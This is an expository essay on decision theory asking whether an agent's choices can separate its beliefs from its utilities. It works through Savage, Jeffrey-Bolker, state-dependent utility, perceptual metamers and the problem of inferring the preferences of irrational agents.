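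The standard example comes from letters that Leonard Savage exchanged with the economist Robert Aumann, and Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, works through several versions of it. Mr. Smith's wife needs an operation that will either cure her or kill her. He is a surgeon, and she would like to know what he thinks of her chances. He privately thinks they are even. If she dies, he will carry on but enjoy whatever money buys him only half as much. The top row of this table describes him correctly, and the other two describe imaginary people who would make all the same bets:

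| Probability of success | Probability of failure | Worth of $1 after success | Worth of $1 after failure | Product for success | Product for failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.56 | 2.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

For instance, all three would rather have $60 if the operation succeeds (expected utility 30) than $100 if it fails (expected utility 25).

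New evidence does not separate them either. Suppose a scan gives a result that is three times as likely if the operation will succeed than if it will fail. Bayes' rule triples the odds of success in every row. Mr. Smith's probability rises from 50% to 75% and the second row's from 67% to 86%, but in both rows the product for success is now six times the product for failure. April and Autumn responded differently to evidence only because Autumn had raised the worth of a single outcome. If she had multiplied the worth of everything in a world where the research works, including the rival cause, by about 11,000, she would have kept acting like April. Inferring beliefs from behaviour over time therefore requires some assumption that limits this kind of rescaling.

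Mr. Smith's bets would correctly reveal his probability that his wife will live if money were worth as much to him whether she lived or died, however much he loved her. He may value her survival enormously, but no bet affects her chances, so that value adds the same amount to the expected utility of every bet. For the same reason, his bets would not reveal how much he wants her to live.

### How the theorems reach a single probability

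Savage's theorem and a later one by Francis Anscombe and Aumann (1963) seem to contradict this, since each derives exactly one probability function from an agent's preferences. Savage infers which of two events an agent thinks is more likely from which one it prefers to bet on for the same prize, as with the walker's bets on rain.

Anscombe and Aumann use prizes that are themselves lotteries with known odds, such as tickets for a fair roulette wheel, which the agent plays after learning the state. An observer can then measure a separate scale of value for each state. On Mr. Smith's scales, an extra dollar adds 0.5 in the state where the operation succeeds and 0.25 in the state where it fails. An axiom requires him to rank all prizes, including the lotteries, in the same order in both states, so the two scales can differ only in their zero points and units. Here the units have a ratio of 2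 to 1. Anscombe and Aumann attribute all of that ratio to probability, which gives 2/3 for success and 1/3 for failure.

This is the second row of the table, the only one in which a dollar is worth the same in both states. So the theorems give a unique probability, but only among descriptions with a state-independent utility. Mr. Smith satisfies all of Savage's axioms, yet the probability the theorem assigns to him differs from what he believes.

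State-independent preferences are easy to confuse with state-independent utility. Mr. Smith has state-independent preferences because he ranks prizes in the same order whatever happens to his wife and prefers the same bets whatever the size of the prize. Observers can test for this. His utility is state-independent only if each prize is also worth the same amount to him in both states, and none of his choices can show whether it is.

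Some kinds of state-dependence do show up in an agent's bets. In another of Baccelli's versions, Mr. Smith would become more cautious if his wife died, so that x dollars would be worth √x to him instead of x. For a prize of $100, he would rather bet on an event with a 10% chance that can happen only if she survives (0.1 × 100 = 10) than on her death (0.5 × 10 = 5). For a prize of $9, he would rather bet on her death (1.5 against 0.9). These choices imply contradictory things about which event is more likely, so the observer can tell that something is wrong.

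A husband also breaks an axiom if he would renounce worldly goods after his wife's death and so would rather not receive money then. He would turn down a free ticket that pays if she dies, as if her death were less likely than an impossible event. But a husband who would be too devastated to care about money breaks no axiom. He would pay nothing for a ticket on her death, so anyone using Savage's method would conclude that he is certain she will live. Baccelli similarly describes an election expert who believes that a candidate she loathes will win, but who would not care about money in that event. Her bets would mislead a client who relied on them.

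### Two currencies

Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane showed in 1990 why it is hard to avoid the problem by choosing a prize whose worth obviously does not vary. *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* (Baccelli 2019) gives a version of their argument with two states and two currencies, which we can set in an election.

If the government wins, a dollar will buy one euro. If it loses, a dollar will buy only half a euro. A trader is indifferent between $100 if the government wins and $100 if it loses. The trader can exchange money freely once the result is known, so an observer can describe every bet in either currency without changing what it is worth:

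| | Government wins | Government loses |
|---|---|---|
| Two equally good bets, in dollars | $100 | $100 |
| The same two bets, in euros | €100 | €50 |
| Probability if a dollar is worth the same in both states | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Probability if a euro is worth the same in both states | 1/3 | 2/3 |

An American economist who treats the dollar's value as constant would conclude that the trader thinks the election is a toss-up. A German economist who treats the euro's value as constant would infer that the trader expects the government to lose, since the trader values €100 on a win only as much as €50 on a loss. Each can represent the trader's ranking of bets with a state-independent utility and a unique probability that satisfy all the axioms. The economists disagree about the probability even though they observed the same preferences.

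Listing both currencies as prizes does not show which economist is right. The trader would prefer $150 to €100 if the government wins, and the reverse if it loses. That violates the condition that a better prize is better in every state, so Savage's theorem no longer applies. To choose between the economists, we would need to know what the trader wants money for and what it will buy after each result. Perhaps neither currency is worth the same in both states, in which case both economists are wrong.

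### Whether the problem matters

Savage replied to Aumann that the prizes should be described more fully. Instead of "$50", the list of prizes for Mr. Smith would include "$50 and the operation has succeeded" and "$50 and the operation has failed". Each of these has a fixed worth, so utility no longer depends on the state. But because Savage's ranking covers every function from states to prizes, Mr. Smith would have to consider an impossible act that gives him "$50 and the operation has succeeded" even if the operation fails. Richard Jeffrey's decision theory ranks events instead of acts, so it does not need such acts, although it lets probability and utility mix in a different way.

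Savage himself admitted to Aumann that the problem is serious, but said he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along" (quoted in Tsakas, 2022, *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*).

Some theorists think nothing better is needed. On their view, state-independence is a convention for splitting the products into two factors, and any split predicts the same choices. An economist could even use only the products and never mention probabilities. This is reasonable if the aim is only to predict which bets Mr. Smith will accept, but it does not help Mrs. Smith decide whether to have the operation. She needs his probability without his feelings about money, just as an investor who consults a property expert wants a forecast of house prices unaffected by which houses the expert already owns.

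The same problem affects scoring rules, the payments that researchers use to reward people for reporting accurate probabilities. A scoring rule offers a menu of bets, so reporting a probability is another choice between acts. Suppose a voter thinks her preferred candidate has a 50% chance of winning, but a prize would be worth three times as much to her if that candidate won. To maximize her expected utility under a common type of scoring rule, she should report 75%. A researcher who took the report at face value might conclude that partisanship had distorted her beliefs, when it had affected only what the prize was worth to her.

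### Asking about hypothetical worlds

One remedy is to measure the utilities separately and divide them out of the products. *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities* (Schmeidler, Karni and Vind, 1983) does this by adding a second set of preferences, which the agent would have under a hypothetical probability distribution over the states. A consistency axiom ties these preferences to the agent's actual ones.

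We could ask Mr. Smith to suppose that his wife is equally likely to live or die, whatever he really thinks. He might say that, under those odds, $50 if she lives would be as good as $100 if she dies. This answer doesn't depend on his own beliefs, so it shows that a dollar is worth twice as much to him if she lives. In his real bets, the products of probability and utility had a ratio of 2 to 1. Dividing by the 2 to 1 ratio of utilities leaves equal probabilities, so he does believe she is equally likely to live or die.

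The 1983 axioms do not guarantee a unique probability. Karni and Mongin (2000), in *On the determination of subjective probability by choices*, explain that the probability depends on which hypothetical distribution the theorist selects, and that this selection is arbitrary. Karni and Schmeidler (2016), in *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences*, use a different system that does give a unique probability. The agent ranks ordinary acts and also ranks lotteries over combinations of state and prize, including lotteries that give the states different odds. Each ranking must satisfy the usual axioms for expected utility, and the two must agree within each state.

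This remedy uses data beyond ordinary choices. Mr. Smith might prefer "$100 and the operation has succeeded" to "$0 and the operation has failed", but nobody can offer him that choice. An observer has to rely on what he says he would prefer, and assume that he can set aside his real beliefs while he answers. Even then, the method can't recover the probability that the devastated husband assigns to his wife's death. It can show that money would be worth nothing to him if she died, so his refusal to bet on her death is no sign that he thinks she will live. But the product of that worth and the probability of her death is then zero, whatever the probability is.

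Baccelli argued in 2015 that any complete solution for someone who cannot influence the outcome has to go beyond choices in this way. Two descriptions with the same products predict the same choice for every possible bet, so observing more bets of the same kind cannot show which one is correct.

### Agents who can affect the outcome

Mr. Smith cannot influence the operation, but some agents can influence the state they are betting on. Jacques Drèze began studying such agents in 1961. His example was an archer who bets on whether he will hit a target. If a bet pays only for a miss, the archer can miss on purpose. Drèze found that this influence can make the archer's beliefs identifiable, although it seems to make his confidence harder to measure.

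Suppose the archer hits 80% of the time when he tries to hit and 10% of the time when he tries to miss. He is also a bad loser, so a dollar is worth only half as much to him after a miss. An observer who does not know any of this could work out from his choices among many bets how heavily he weighs a dollar in each case:

| | Weight of a dollar after a hit | Weight of a dollar after a miss |
|---|---|---|
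| Bets where he tries to hit | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Bets where he tries to miss | 0.10 | 0.45 |

Each weight is a probability multiplied by the worth of a dollar. If a dollar is worth h after a hit and m after a miss, dividing each weight by h or m gives a probability. The two probabilities in each row must add up to 1:

0.80/h + 0.10/m = 1

0.10/h + 0.45/m = 1

The only solution is h = 1 and m = 0.5. The observer can now see that the archer is a bad loser, and that he gives himself an 80% chance of hitting when he tries to hit and a 10% chance when he tries to miss. Mr. Smith's bets provide only one equation for two unknowns, so infinitely many descriptions fit him. Baccelli showed in 2019 that, in general, for only one description to fit, the agent's bets must reveal at least as many independent probability distributions as there are states.

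These are ordinary choices, but the observer has to assume that the worth of a dollar depends only on whether the archer hits, and not on which bet he took or how he shot. Baccelli points out that this assumption is essential, because without it the original problem returns for each bet separately. His version also assumes that every way of influencing the outcome takes the same effort. The method does not work for facts that are already settled or events the agent cannot influence.

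Baccelli also found that agents with no influence over the state can provide the extra equations if they do not maximize expected utility. For example, someone who considers several probability distributions, and judges each bet by the one that makes it look worst, acts on different probabilities for different bets, as the archer does. But those distributions may reflect the person's caution as well as their beliefs. Baccelli concludes that choices still do not identify the beliefs of an expected-utility maximizer with no influence over the state.

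An experimenter can sometimes influence the state instead. Tsakas (2021), in *Identification of misreported beliefs*, uses this to find out whether a reported probability is too high or too low. The experimenter offers the candidate's supporter who reported 75% a choice between two coin tosses. In one, heads brings her a prize and the candidate's campaign a donation, and tails brings neither. In the other, heads brings the prize and tails brings the donation. Both tosses give her the same chance of the prize and the candidate the same chance of the donation, so how much she wants the candidate to win does not affect her choice.

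They differ in whether the prize comes with the donation. If the donation raises the candidate's chance from 50% to 60%, a prize that comes with it has an expected worth of 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.2, compared with 2 for a prize without it. She should therefore choose the toss that combines them. That choice shows that money is worth more to her if the candidate wins, so her report was too high. The experimenter does not learn how much too high the report was, but needs to know only that donations help the campaign.

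### Betting on a proxy

*Belief identification by proxy* (Tsakas, 2023) recovers the probability itself by having the agent bet on a second uncertain fact, called a proxy. Its running example is a woman whose husband is paralysed by Guillain-Barré syndrome and may recover within a year. She thinks he has a 10% chance. But she would value money far more if he recovered and they could enjoy it together, so she is indifferent between $10 if he recovers and $90 if he does not. The conventional method assumes that a dollar is worth the same to her either way, and so it puts her belief at 90%. Her bets are consistent with her true belief if a dollar is worth 81 times as much to her when he recovers, since 0.1 × 81 × 10 = 0.9 × 1 × 90.

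Suppose doctors enter the husband in a trial of a promising drug. He has a 50% chance of getting the drug and otherwise gets a placebo, and nobody tells his wife which. Whether he got the drug is the proxy. The observer offers her two kinds of bet on it, one that pays only if he recovers and another that pays only if he does not. If $100 for "he recovers and had the drug" is as good to her as $80 for "he recovers", she must think there is an 80% chance that he had the drug if he recovers. She gets either payment only if he recovers, so the factor of 81 cancels out. Similar bets that pay only if he stays paralysed show that she thinks there is a 40% chance that he had the drug in that case.

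The observer can now work out her belief about his recovery, without asking her to bet on it directly. Let r be her probability that he recovers, given that he is in the trial. The chance that he had the drug must come to 50% overall, so

0.8r + 0.4(1 − r) = 0.5,

which gives r = 0.25. This is higher than her original 10% because he may have had the drug. To remove that effect, the observer calculates the probability of recovery given that he had the placebo:

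0.2 × 0.25 ÷ 0.5 = 0.1.

The placebo makes no difference to his chances, so this is her original belief. The calculation requires her to update by Bayes' rule and the proxy to be related to the state. If she thought the drug was useless, both kinds of bet would give 50%, and the observer couldn't determine r.

Tsakas's method uses only ordinary bets, but on combinations of two facts. This is compatible with Baccelli's argument that choices alone are not enough, because Tsakas adds an assumption that no choice can confirm. The wife must have no stake in the proxy once she knows whether her husband has recovered, so that a dollar after a recovery is worth the same to her whether or not the drug caused it. Suppose instead that if he recovered on the drug, he would have to keep buying it, and money would be twice as valuable to her. Her bets would then suggest that he had the drug in 89% of the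 cases where he recovers, and the calculation would give 4.5%, which is still much closer to the correct 10% than 90% is.

Savage's assumption has to hold for whatever event the observer is interested in, even if the agent cares deeply about it. Tsakas's observer can choose the proxy after seeing what the agent cares about. If the price of the drug is a worry, the observer could use a doctor's prediction that the husband will recover, and tell the wife there is a 50% chance that the doctor is a charlatan whose predictions are pure noise. She would then bet on whether the doctor is genuine. Once she knows whether her husband has recovered, she has little reason to value money differently depending on whether the doctor is genuine.

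## Preferences over events, where probability and utility can be mixed

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey avoided Savage's impossible acts by having the agent rank events instead. An event is anything that may turn out to be true, such as rain tomorrow, the walker taking her umbrella, or both. In *The Logic of Decision* (1965), acts, states and outcomes are all events, and each has both a probability P and a value V. V is how good the agent would expect things to be on learning that the event is true. The ranking excludes events that the agent considers impossible.

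Savage gave a refreshing swim with friends as an example of an outcome. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, objects that the swimmer might get cramp, and might then drown. Suppose a swim is worth 5 without cramp and −10 with it, and one swim in ten brings cramp. The swim is then worth 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × (−10) = 3.5. The −10 is itself an average over drowning and surviving. In Jeffrey's theory every event divides further in this way, so no event has a value independent of the agent's beliefs.

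For two events A and B that cannot both happen, the rule is

V(A or B) = [P(A) V(A) + P(B) V(B)] ÷ [P(A) + P(B)].

The mathematician Ethan Bolker worked out which rankings of events have this form, and explained the result to philosophers in *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability* (1967). The ranking must be complete, consistent and continuous, and meet two further conditions. One of these, averaging, requires "A or B" to lie between A and B in the ranking.

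The impartiality axiom concerns a test for equal probability. Suppose A and B are equally good and C is better. If A is less likely than B, then "A or C" is better news than "B or C", because it makes C more likely. An agent who is indifferent between "A or C" and "B or C" must therefore think A and B equally likely. Impartiality requires the test to give the same answer for every C that is better or worse than A and B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* reports that Jeffrey admitted "the axiom is there because we need it". Broome replies that Savage's condition about bets is no better justified, since its rationale also presupposes expected utility.

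Bolker proved that some pair of P and V reproduces any ranking that meets these conditions. But more than one pair usually does.

### Events as arrows

Let Q be the product of an event's probability and its value, Q = P × V. Jeffrey's rule then becomes a simple sum:

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B)

Q(A or B) = Q(A) + Q(B)

We can draw each event as an arrow that runs P units to the right and Q units up, or down if Q is negative. We join two events that cannot both happen by placing their arrows end to end. An arrow's slope, Q ÷ P, is the value of the event, so the agent prefers events whose arrows have a higher slope. Vladimir Nesov described preferences by such pairs of numbers in 2009, and Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski later developed the geometry.

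The ranking does not determine where the axes go. Choose four numbers a, b, c and d, and define

P* = dP + cQ

Q* = bP + aQ.

The new quantities also add when events join, and the new value of an event is V* = Q* ÷ P* = (b + aV) ÷ (d + cV). For any two events E and F,

V*(E) − V*(F) = (ad − bc) × [V(E) − V(F)] ÷ [(d + cV(E)) × (d + cV(F))].

If ad − bc is positive, and d + cV is positive for every event, this difference has the same sign as V(E) − V(F), so every preference stays the same. The second condition also keeps the new probabilities positive, and they can be scaled to add up to 1. Bolker proved that no other changes preserve the ranking.

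The numbers a and b can change the unit and zero point of utility, as in any expected-utility theory. What is new is that c can also change the probabilities. If we set the zero point so that the agent's situation as a whole has a value of 0, the new probabilities are P* = P × (1 + cV). A positive c raises the probability of good events and lowers that of bad ones. In his 1998 talk *The Logic of Decision*, Bolker called this looser kind of uniqueness "weird", in contrast to the classic kind.

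### The two paths

In Demski's example, a traveller must choose between a left path and a right path in one of two possible worlds. In Left World, the left path leads to a rich and generous city and the right path to badlands full of bandits. In Right World, the right path leads to a pleasant village and the left path to a swamp. The traveller has not decided yet and considers all four combinations of world and path equally likely. In the next table, P* = P + 0.5Q and Q is unchanged.

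| Event | P | V | Q | P* | V* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left path in Left World (city) | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.667 |
| Right path in Left World (badlands) | 0.25 | −1 | −0.25 | 0.125 | −2 |
| Right path in Right World (village) | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.3125 | 0.4 |
| Left path in Right World (swamp) | 0.25 | −0.5 | −0.125 | 0.1875 | −0.667 |
| Going left | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.5625 | 0.222 |
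| Going right | 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.125 | 0.4375 | −0.286 |

The traveller goes left under both descriptions. In the original one, the choice of path has no bearing on which world this is. In the new one, the traveller treats the choice as evidence about the world, because the chance of Left World is two thirds (0.375 ÷ 0.5625) given that the traveller goes left and 29% given that the traveller goes right. Since the values run from −1 to 1, c can be anything between −1 and 1, and the chance of Left World given "left" can be anything between 0 and 80%.

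The two descriptions can even differ on which of two events is more likely. Suppose someone tosses a coin and nothing depends on the result. In the original description, the traveller thinks "right path in Left World" is twice as likely as "left path in Left World, and the coin lands heads", at 0.25 against 0.125. In the new description, the first event is less likely than the second, at 0.125 against 0.1875.

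Watching how the traveller responds to evidence does not distinguish the two descriptions. If a signpost shows that this is Right World, the right path is worth more than the left under both (0.5 against −0.5 in one, 0.4 against −0.667 in the other). The descriptions also agree after the traveller learns of any other event, because learning it only narrows the ranking to events in which it is true, and they already agree on that part of the ranking.

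But the ranking does reveal some of the traveller's beliefs. Left World and Right World both have an average value of 0, so each keeps its probability of 50% whatever c is. In general, the ranking fixes the relative probabilities of equally good events, and the Impartiality test measures these. An observer can tell that the traveller finds the two worlds equally likely, but not whether the traveller sees a link between world and path. Mr. Smith's bets on his wife's operation revealed less, because with a state-dependent utility they fitted any probability of success strictly between 0 and 1.

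The remaining freedom is enough for a preference to take over the role of a belief. *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?* cites Nesov's point that two probability functions can represent the same preferences as a probability and a utility. In the example, adding 2 to each of the four original values and halving the result changes only the zero point and unit of utility. The four values of Q then become 0.375, 0.125, 0.3125 and 0.1875, which are all positive and add up to 1, so they form a probability function. The new description uses these same four numbers as the traveller's beliefs.

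### When the probability is unique

The requirement that d + cV stay positive limits how much probability and utility can be mixed. If utility has no upper bound, c cannot be negative, because d + cV would then be negative for some events. For the same reason, c cannot be positive if utility has no lower bound. If an agent's utility is unbounded in both directions, c must therefore be 0, so its probabilities are unique and its utility is fixed except for zero point and unit.

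Savage's theory excludes unbounded utilities because of the St. Petersburg paradox. In the paradox, a gamble offers a 1/2 chance of a prize with utility 2, a 1/4 chance of one with utility 4, a 1/8 chance of one with utility 8, and so on. Each prize adds 1 to the expected utility, so the total is infinite. Jeffrey's theory can allow unbounded utilities because it does not let a theorist attach probabilities to prizes at will, so the agent need not rank this gamble.

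No finite set of comparisons can show that utility is unbounded, and Broome complains that the known test for it is hard to interpret. But a wide range of utilities is nearly as informative as an unbounded one. Suppose the traveller also considers outcomes worth 1,000 and −1,000, both extremely unlikely and equally so. Then c must lie between −0.001 and 0.001, and the chance of Left World given "left" must lie between 49.96% and 50.04%. The probabilities of the extreme outcomes can still change a lot, but the traveller's beliefs about cities and swamps are almost fixed.

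### Whether this makes them inseparable

Bolker's result shows that a ranking of events does not separate belief from utility when utility is bounded above or below. Extra data or assumptions might separate them, so the result does not show that there is no fact about which part of a preference is belief.

Savage's framework has more data to work with, because the agent also ranks gambles that nobody could arrange. Suppose we could offer the traveller a coin toss, with heads leading to the city and tails to the badlands. If the traveller thinks the coin is fair, the toss is worth 0 under the original description, the same as their present situation. With the new utilities it is worth 0.5 × 0.667 + 0.5 × (−2) = −0.667, so the traveller should refuse it. If the traveller is indifferent, only the original description seems to fit.

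Jeffrey's theory allows another explanation, in which the traveller is cautious and believes in luck, thinking that a coin with these stakes lands heads 75% of the time. The toss is then worth 0.75 × 0.667 + 0.25 × (−2) = 0 under the new description too. Such a belief is impossible in Savage's framework, where the probability of a state cannot depend on which act the agent chooses.

Defenders of Jeffrey think the drawbacks of this exclusion outweigh its benefits. Besides objecting to the impossible acts, *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* points out that Savage gives agents no probabilities for their own acts, although an agent that is part of the world can have opinions about what it will do. The philosopher Isaac Levi objected that such probabilities make no sense. James Joyce and Wlodek Rabinowicz, whose answers the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites, hold that they do make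 sense and that deliberation often needs them. In the example, these probabilities are harmless because the value of going left depends only on what is likely if the traveller goes left. Savage also gets a unique probability only by assuming a state-independent utility.

A more modest addition is to let the agent rank conditional prospects, such as "if this is Left World, I go left, and if it is Right World, I go right". To value such a prospect, Bradley (2006), in *A Unified Bayesian Decision Theory*, weights the value of each branch by the probability of its "if" clause. He proves that if preferences over these prospects meet his axioms, they determine a unique probability.

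In the two-path example, the conditional prospect and the plain event that the traveller's path matches the world are both worth 0.75 under the original description. Under the new one, the conditional prospect is worth 0.5 × 0.667 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.533. The plain event is worth 0.545, because learning that the path matched raises the probability of Left World from 50% to about 55%. A traveller who is indifferent between the two therefore fits only the original description. But this test works only if the traveller distinguishes the two prospects and values the conditional one by Bradley's rule.

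Another proposal is to require that acts carry no evidence about states. In the two-path example, only c = 0 meets this requirement, but in other cases more than one value of c does. Suppose the left path is worth 0.8 in Left World and −0.4 in Right World, the right path is worth 0.2 and −0.6, and all four combinations again have a probability of 0.25. Setting c to 1 raises the chance of Left World from 50% to 75% whichever path the traveller takes, so the path carries no evidence about the world in either description. Adding the option of staying at home, worth 0 in both worlds, would remove the ambiguity. With c = 1, staying at home would leave the chance of Left World at 50% while going left would still raise it to 75%, so the traveller's choice would carry evidence about the world.

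The requirement is also wrong for agents who see their acts as evidence. Broome discusses a game between twins who think alike. Each gets 5 if both act nicely and 1 if both act nastily. If they differ, the nasty one gets 7 and the nice one gets nothing. If a player is 90% sure her twin will match her, acting nicely has a value of 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and acting nastily has a value of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 7 = 1.6. An observer who assumed that her act carried no evidence about her twin would misread her beliefs.

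Many philosophers think she should still act nastily, because doing so gives her a better outcome whatever her twin does, and her act does not influence her twin's. Broome answers that Jeffrey's numbers still measure how good each act would be as news, even if they do not determine what she should do.

If an agent chooses by what its acts cause, an observer can use its choices to tell apart descriptions that Jeffrey's ranking cannot distinguish. Suppose the traveller could also stay at home for a guaranteed utility of 0.1, but thinks they are very unlikely to do so. Under the original description, going left is worth 0.25, so the traveller goes. Under the new one, an agent that doesn't treat its own choice as evidence gives each world a probability of about 50%. Going left is then worth about 0.5 × 0.667 − 0.5 × 0.667 = 0, and staying at home is worth about 0.095, so the agent stays. The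 observer can use this test only if they already know how the agent decides.

The physicist Edwin Jaynes would fix the probabilities before considering any choice. *Prior Probabilities* (Jaynes, 1968) starts from the requirement that people with the same information should assign the same probabilities. Its main rule is to choose the probabilities with the greatest entropy, −Σ p log p, among those that fit the information. This spreads probability as evenly as the information allows. If the traveller knows only that there are four possible combinations, the rule gives each a probability of 0.25, regardless of how the traveller feels about bandits. The entropy is then 1.39, compared with 1.31 for the new probabilities.

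This is a good reason to treat probability as more than an arbitrary component of a preference, but it does not tell an observer what a given agent believes. The agent may not follow Jaynes's rules, and the observer may not know what information the agent has. Jaynes also restricts the rules to information precise enough to check against a proposed set of probabilities, and he needs a further principle for continuous quantities. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Joyce instead concludes from Bolker's theorem that we should not expect reasonable conditions on preferences to fix beliefs. He thinks a theorist who wants a unique probability can add separate conditions on which events the agent finds more likely.

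Financial traders mix probability and utility every day and can still tell them apart. Suppose a share will be worth either $120 or $80 next year, each with a probability of 50%, and interest rates are zero. Its expected value is $100, but it sells for $95 because investors value an extra dollar more in bad times. A trader can reproduce that price by pretending that investors are indifferent to risk and that the chance of a rise is only 37.5%, since 0.375 × 120 + 0.625 × 80 = 95. The adjusted probabilities, 37.5% and 62.5%, are called risk-neutral probabilities. If people can trade every risk and nobody can make a profit without taking a risk, only one set of risk-neutral probabilities fits the market's prices.

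The trader's method weights each state by the value of an extra dollar there, whereas Jeffrey's mixing weights it by how good the state is overall. But both can replace aversion to risk with higher probabilities for bad outcomes. For example, going from the traveller's new description back to the original raises the probability of the badlands and removes some of the aversion to risk. Risk-neutral probabilities are useful for pricing an option on the share, but a bank that wants to know how often such shares fall should still use 50%.

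## What behaviour across many tasks can reveal

Mr. Smith's bets and the traveller's choice of path each concerned a single situation. An observer of a person or an AI system can often collect more data, such as a long record of learning, responses to many different goals, or behaviour in altered environments. Such data resolves some ambiguities, usually with an extra assumption, but others remain however long the observer watches.

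### Beliefs and costs that fit the same responses

The complete class theorem, a result in statistics, guarantees that any admissible decision rule can be explained as optimal for at least one combination of prior beliefs and a loss function (Daunizeau, den Ouden and colleagues, 2010, *Observing the Observer (I)*). A loss function measures how bad each action is in each state of the world. A rule is admissible if no other rule does at least as well in every state and better in at least one.

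Suppose a doctor has a test that detects an illness in five out of six ill patients and gives a false alarm for one in four healthy patients. The loss is 6 for leaving an ill patient untreated and 4 for treating a healthy one.

| Rule | Expected cost if the patient is ill | Expected cost if the patient is healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 0 | 4 |
| Treat after a positive test | 1 | 1 |
| Treat nobody | 6 | 0 |
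| Treat after a negative test | 5 | 3 |

The last rule is not admissible, because treating only after a positive test is better for both ill and healthy patients. Treating only after a positive test is best for any doctor who, before seeing the result, thinks the patient's chance of being ill is between 17% and 75%. If the doctor thought a missed illness was twice as bad as assumed here, the same rule would be best for any chance between 9% and 60%. Every admissible rule is best under some combination of beliefs and preferences, so we learn little about what the doctor believes by finding one that fits.

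Researchers who study perception face the same problem. Manning, Naecker and colleagues (2023), in *A General Framework for Inferring Bayesian Ideal Observer Models from Psychophysical Data*, describe their standard model. It works like one step of the Kalman filter, with a person's prior expectations in place of the prediction. If the expectations have mean ν and standard deviation γ, and the noise in the measurement m has standard deviation σ, the best estimate is

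α m + (1 − α) ν, where α = γ² ÷ (γ² + σ²).

Researchers usually assume a loss function and infer the prior from people's errors. Manning and colleagues warn that if the prior can have any shape, it can explain almost any bias.

For example, a volunteer hears two clicks and tries to reproduce the interval between them. The standard deviation is 100 milliseconds for her expectations and 50 for her measurements, so α is 0.8. If she expects intervals of 800 milliseconds on average and aims for the true length, her response is 0.8m + 160. If she expects 700 milliseconds on average and aims 20 milliseconds long, because the experimenter penalizes short responses more than long ones, her response is 0.8m + 140 + 20, which is the same.

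Sohn and Jazayeri (2021), in *Validating model-based Bayesian integration using prior–cost metamers*, call pairs of priors and costs metamers if they have the same best policy. The term comes from colour vision, where it refers to different mixtures of light that look identical. Sohn and Jazayeri used metamers to test whether people have separate internal models of priors and costs or simply learn by trial and error which responses work. They switched people from one pair to a metamer of it, which changed the correct internal models but not the best policy.

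In the example, the experimenter would shorten the average interval from 800 to 700 milliseconds and start rewarding responses that were 20 milliseconds too long. A trial-and-error learner has no reason to change, because the old responses are still the best ones. Someone with separate models of the intervals and the scoring has to revise both. If she notices the shorter intervals first, her responses become 20 milliseconds too short, then recover once she learns the new scoring. This temporary error is evidence of separate models, although it would not appear in someone who had them but learned both changes at exactly the same speed.

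Sohn and Jazayeri found evidence that people keep separate models of expectations and costs when they time intervals, but not when they adjust to a cursor that moves at an angle to their hand. Researchers had explained behaviour in both tasks with the same Bayesian theory, so a good fit to that theory does not show that people keep expectations and costs apart. The same person may keep them apart in one task but not in another.

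If a volunteer does have separate models, changing the noise can show which pair she uses. Suppose the experimenter muffles the clicks until her measurements have a standard deviation of 100 milliseconds, which lowers α to 0.5. With the first pair her response becomes 0.5m + 400, and with the second 0.5m + 370. If the observer sees 370, the two conditions give

0.2ν + d = 160

0.5ν + d = 370,

where d is how far she aims beyond the true length. The solution is ν = 700 and d = 20.

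*Inverse decision-making using neural amortized Bayesian actors* (2024) reports the ambiguity in a task where people reach for a target. People may undershoot because they expect closer targets or because overshooting is worse. The method's estimates of these two factors were correlated, so a change in one could offset a change in the other. According to the conference abstract *People's cost functions in sensorimotor decision-making reveal complex effort costs*, data from several levels of perceptual uncertainty can resolve such ambiguities when the cost includes effort. This works only if the costs stay the same as the uncertainty changes, which may not have been true of Straub and Rothkopf's volunteers.

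Experimenters can also vary the prior and the loss function directly. In *Internal Representations of Temporal Statistics and Feedback Calibrate Motor-Sensory Interval Timing*, Acerbi, Wolpert and Vijayakumar (2012) varied the prior by drawing time intervals from distributions that ranged from flat to two-peaked, and the loss function by calculating people's errors in different ways.

### Agents that may be irrational

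These methods assume that people choose well given their beliefs and costs, but people forget things, plan only a few steps ahead and make systematic mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can infer without knowing how rational the agent is. They describe the agent by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner includes all the agent's skills and biases. The observer knows the policy π and the environment perfectly, and looks for a pair (p, R) such that p(R) = π.

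Every reward function is part of some such pair, because a planner could produce π whatever reward it received. Consider the walker who takes her umbrella when rain is likely. We would normally say that she wants to stay dry and plans sensibly, but these descriptions also fit:

- She wants nothing, and her planner produces this behaviour regardless.
- She wants to perform exactly the actions that she performs, and her planner always picks the most rewarding action.
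- She wants to avoid exactly those actions, and her planner always picks the least rewarding one.
- She wants to get wet, and is as bad at it as a sensible person is good at staying dry.

Watching a person in more environments does not reveal whether she wants to stay dry and plans well, or wants to get wet and always chooses the worst plan for it. Either way, she would act the same in every environment.

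Choosing the simplest description does not reliably pick out the sensible one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description. Adding one line that runs the planner on the reward turns any planner-reward pair into a program for the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. The first three descriptions in the list are about as simple as possible because they consist of the policy and a few fixed lines. For example, if "plan sensibly to stay dry" is a very short program for what the walker does, then "want to do whatever someone planning sensibly to stay dry would do" is only slightly longer. The last description reverses the signs of the sensible description's planner and reward, so the two are about equally simple.

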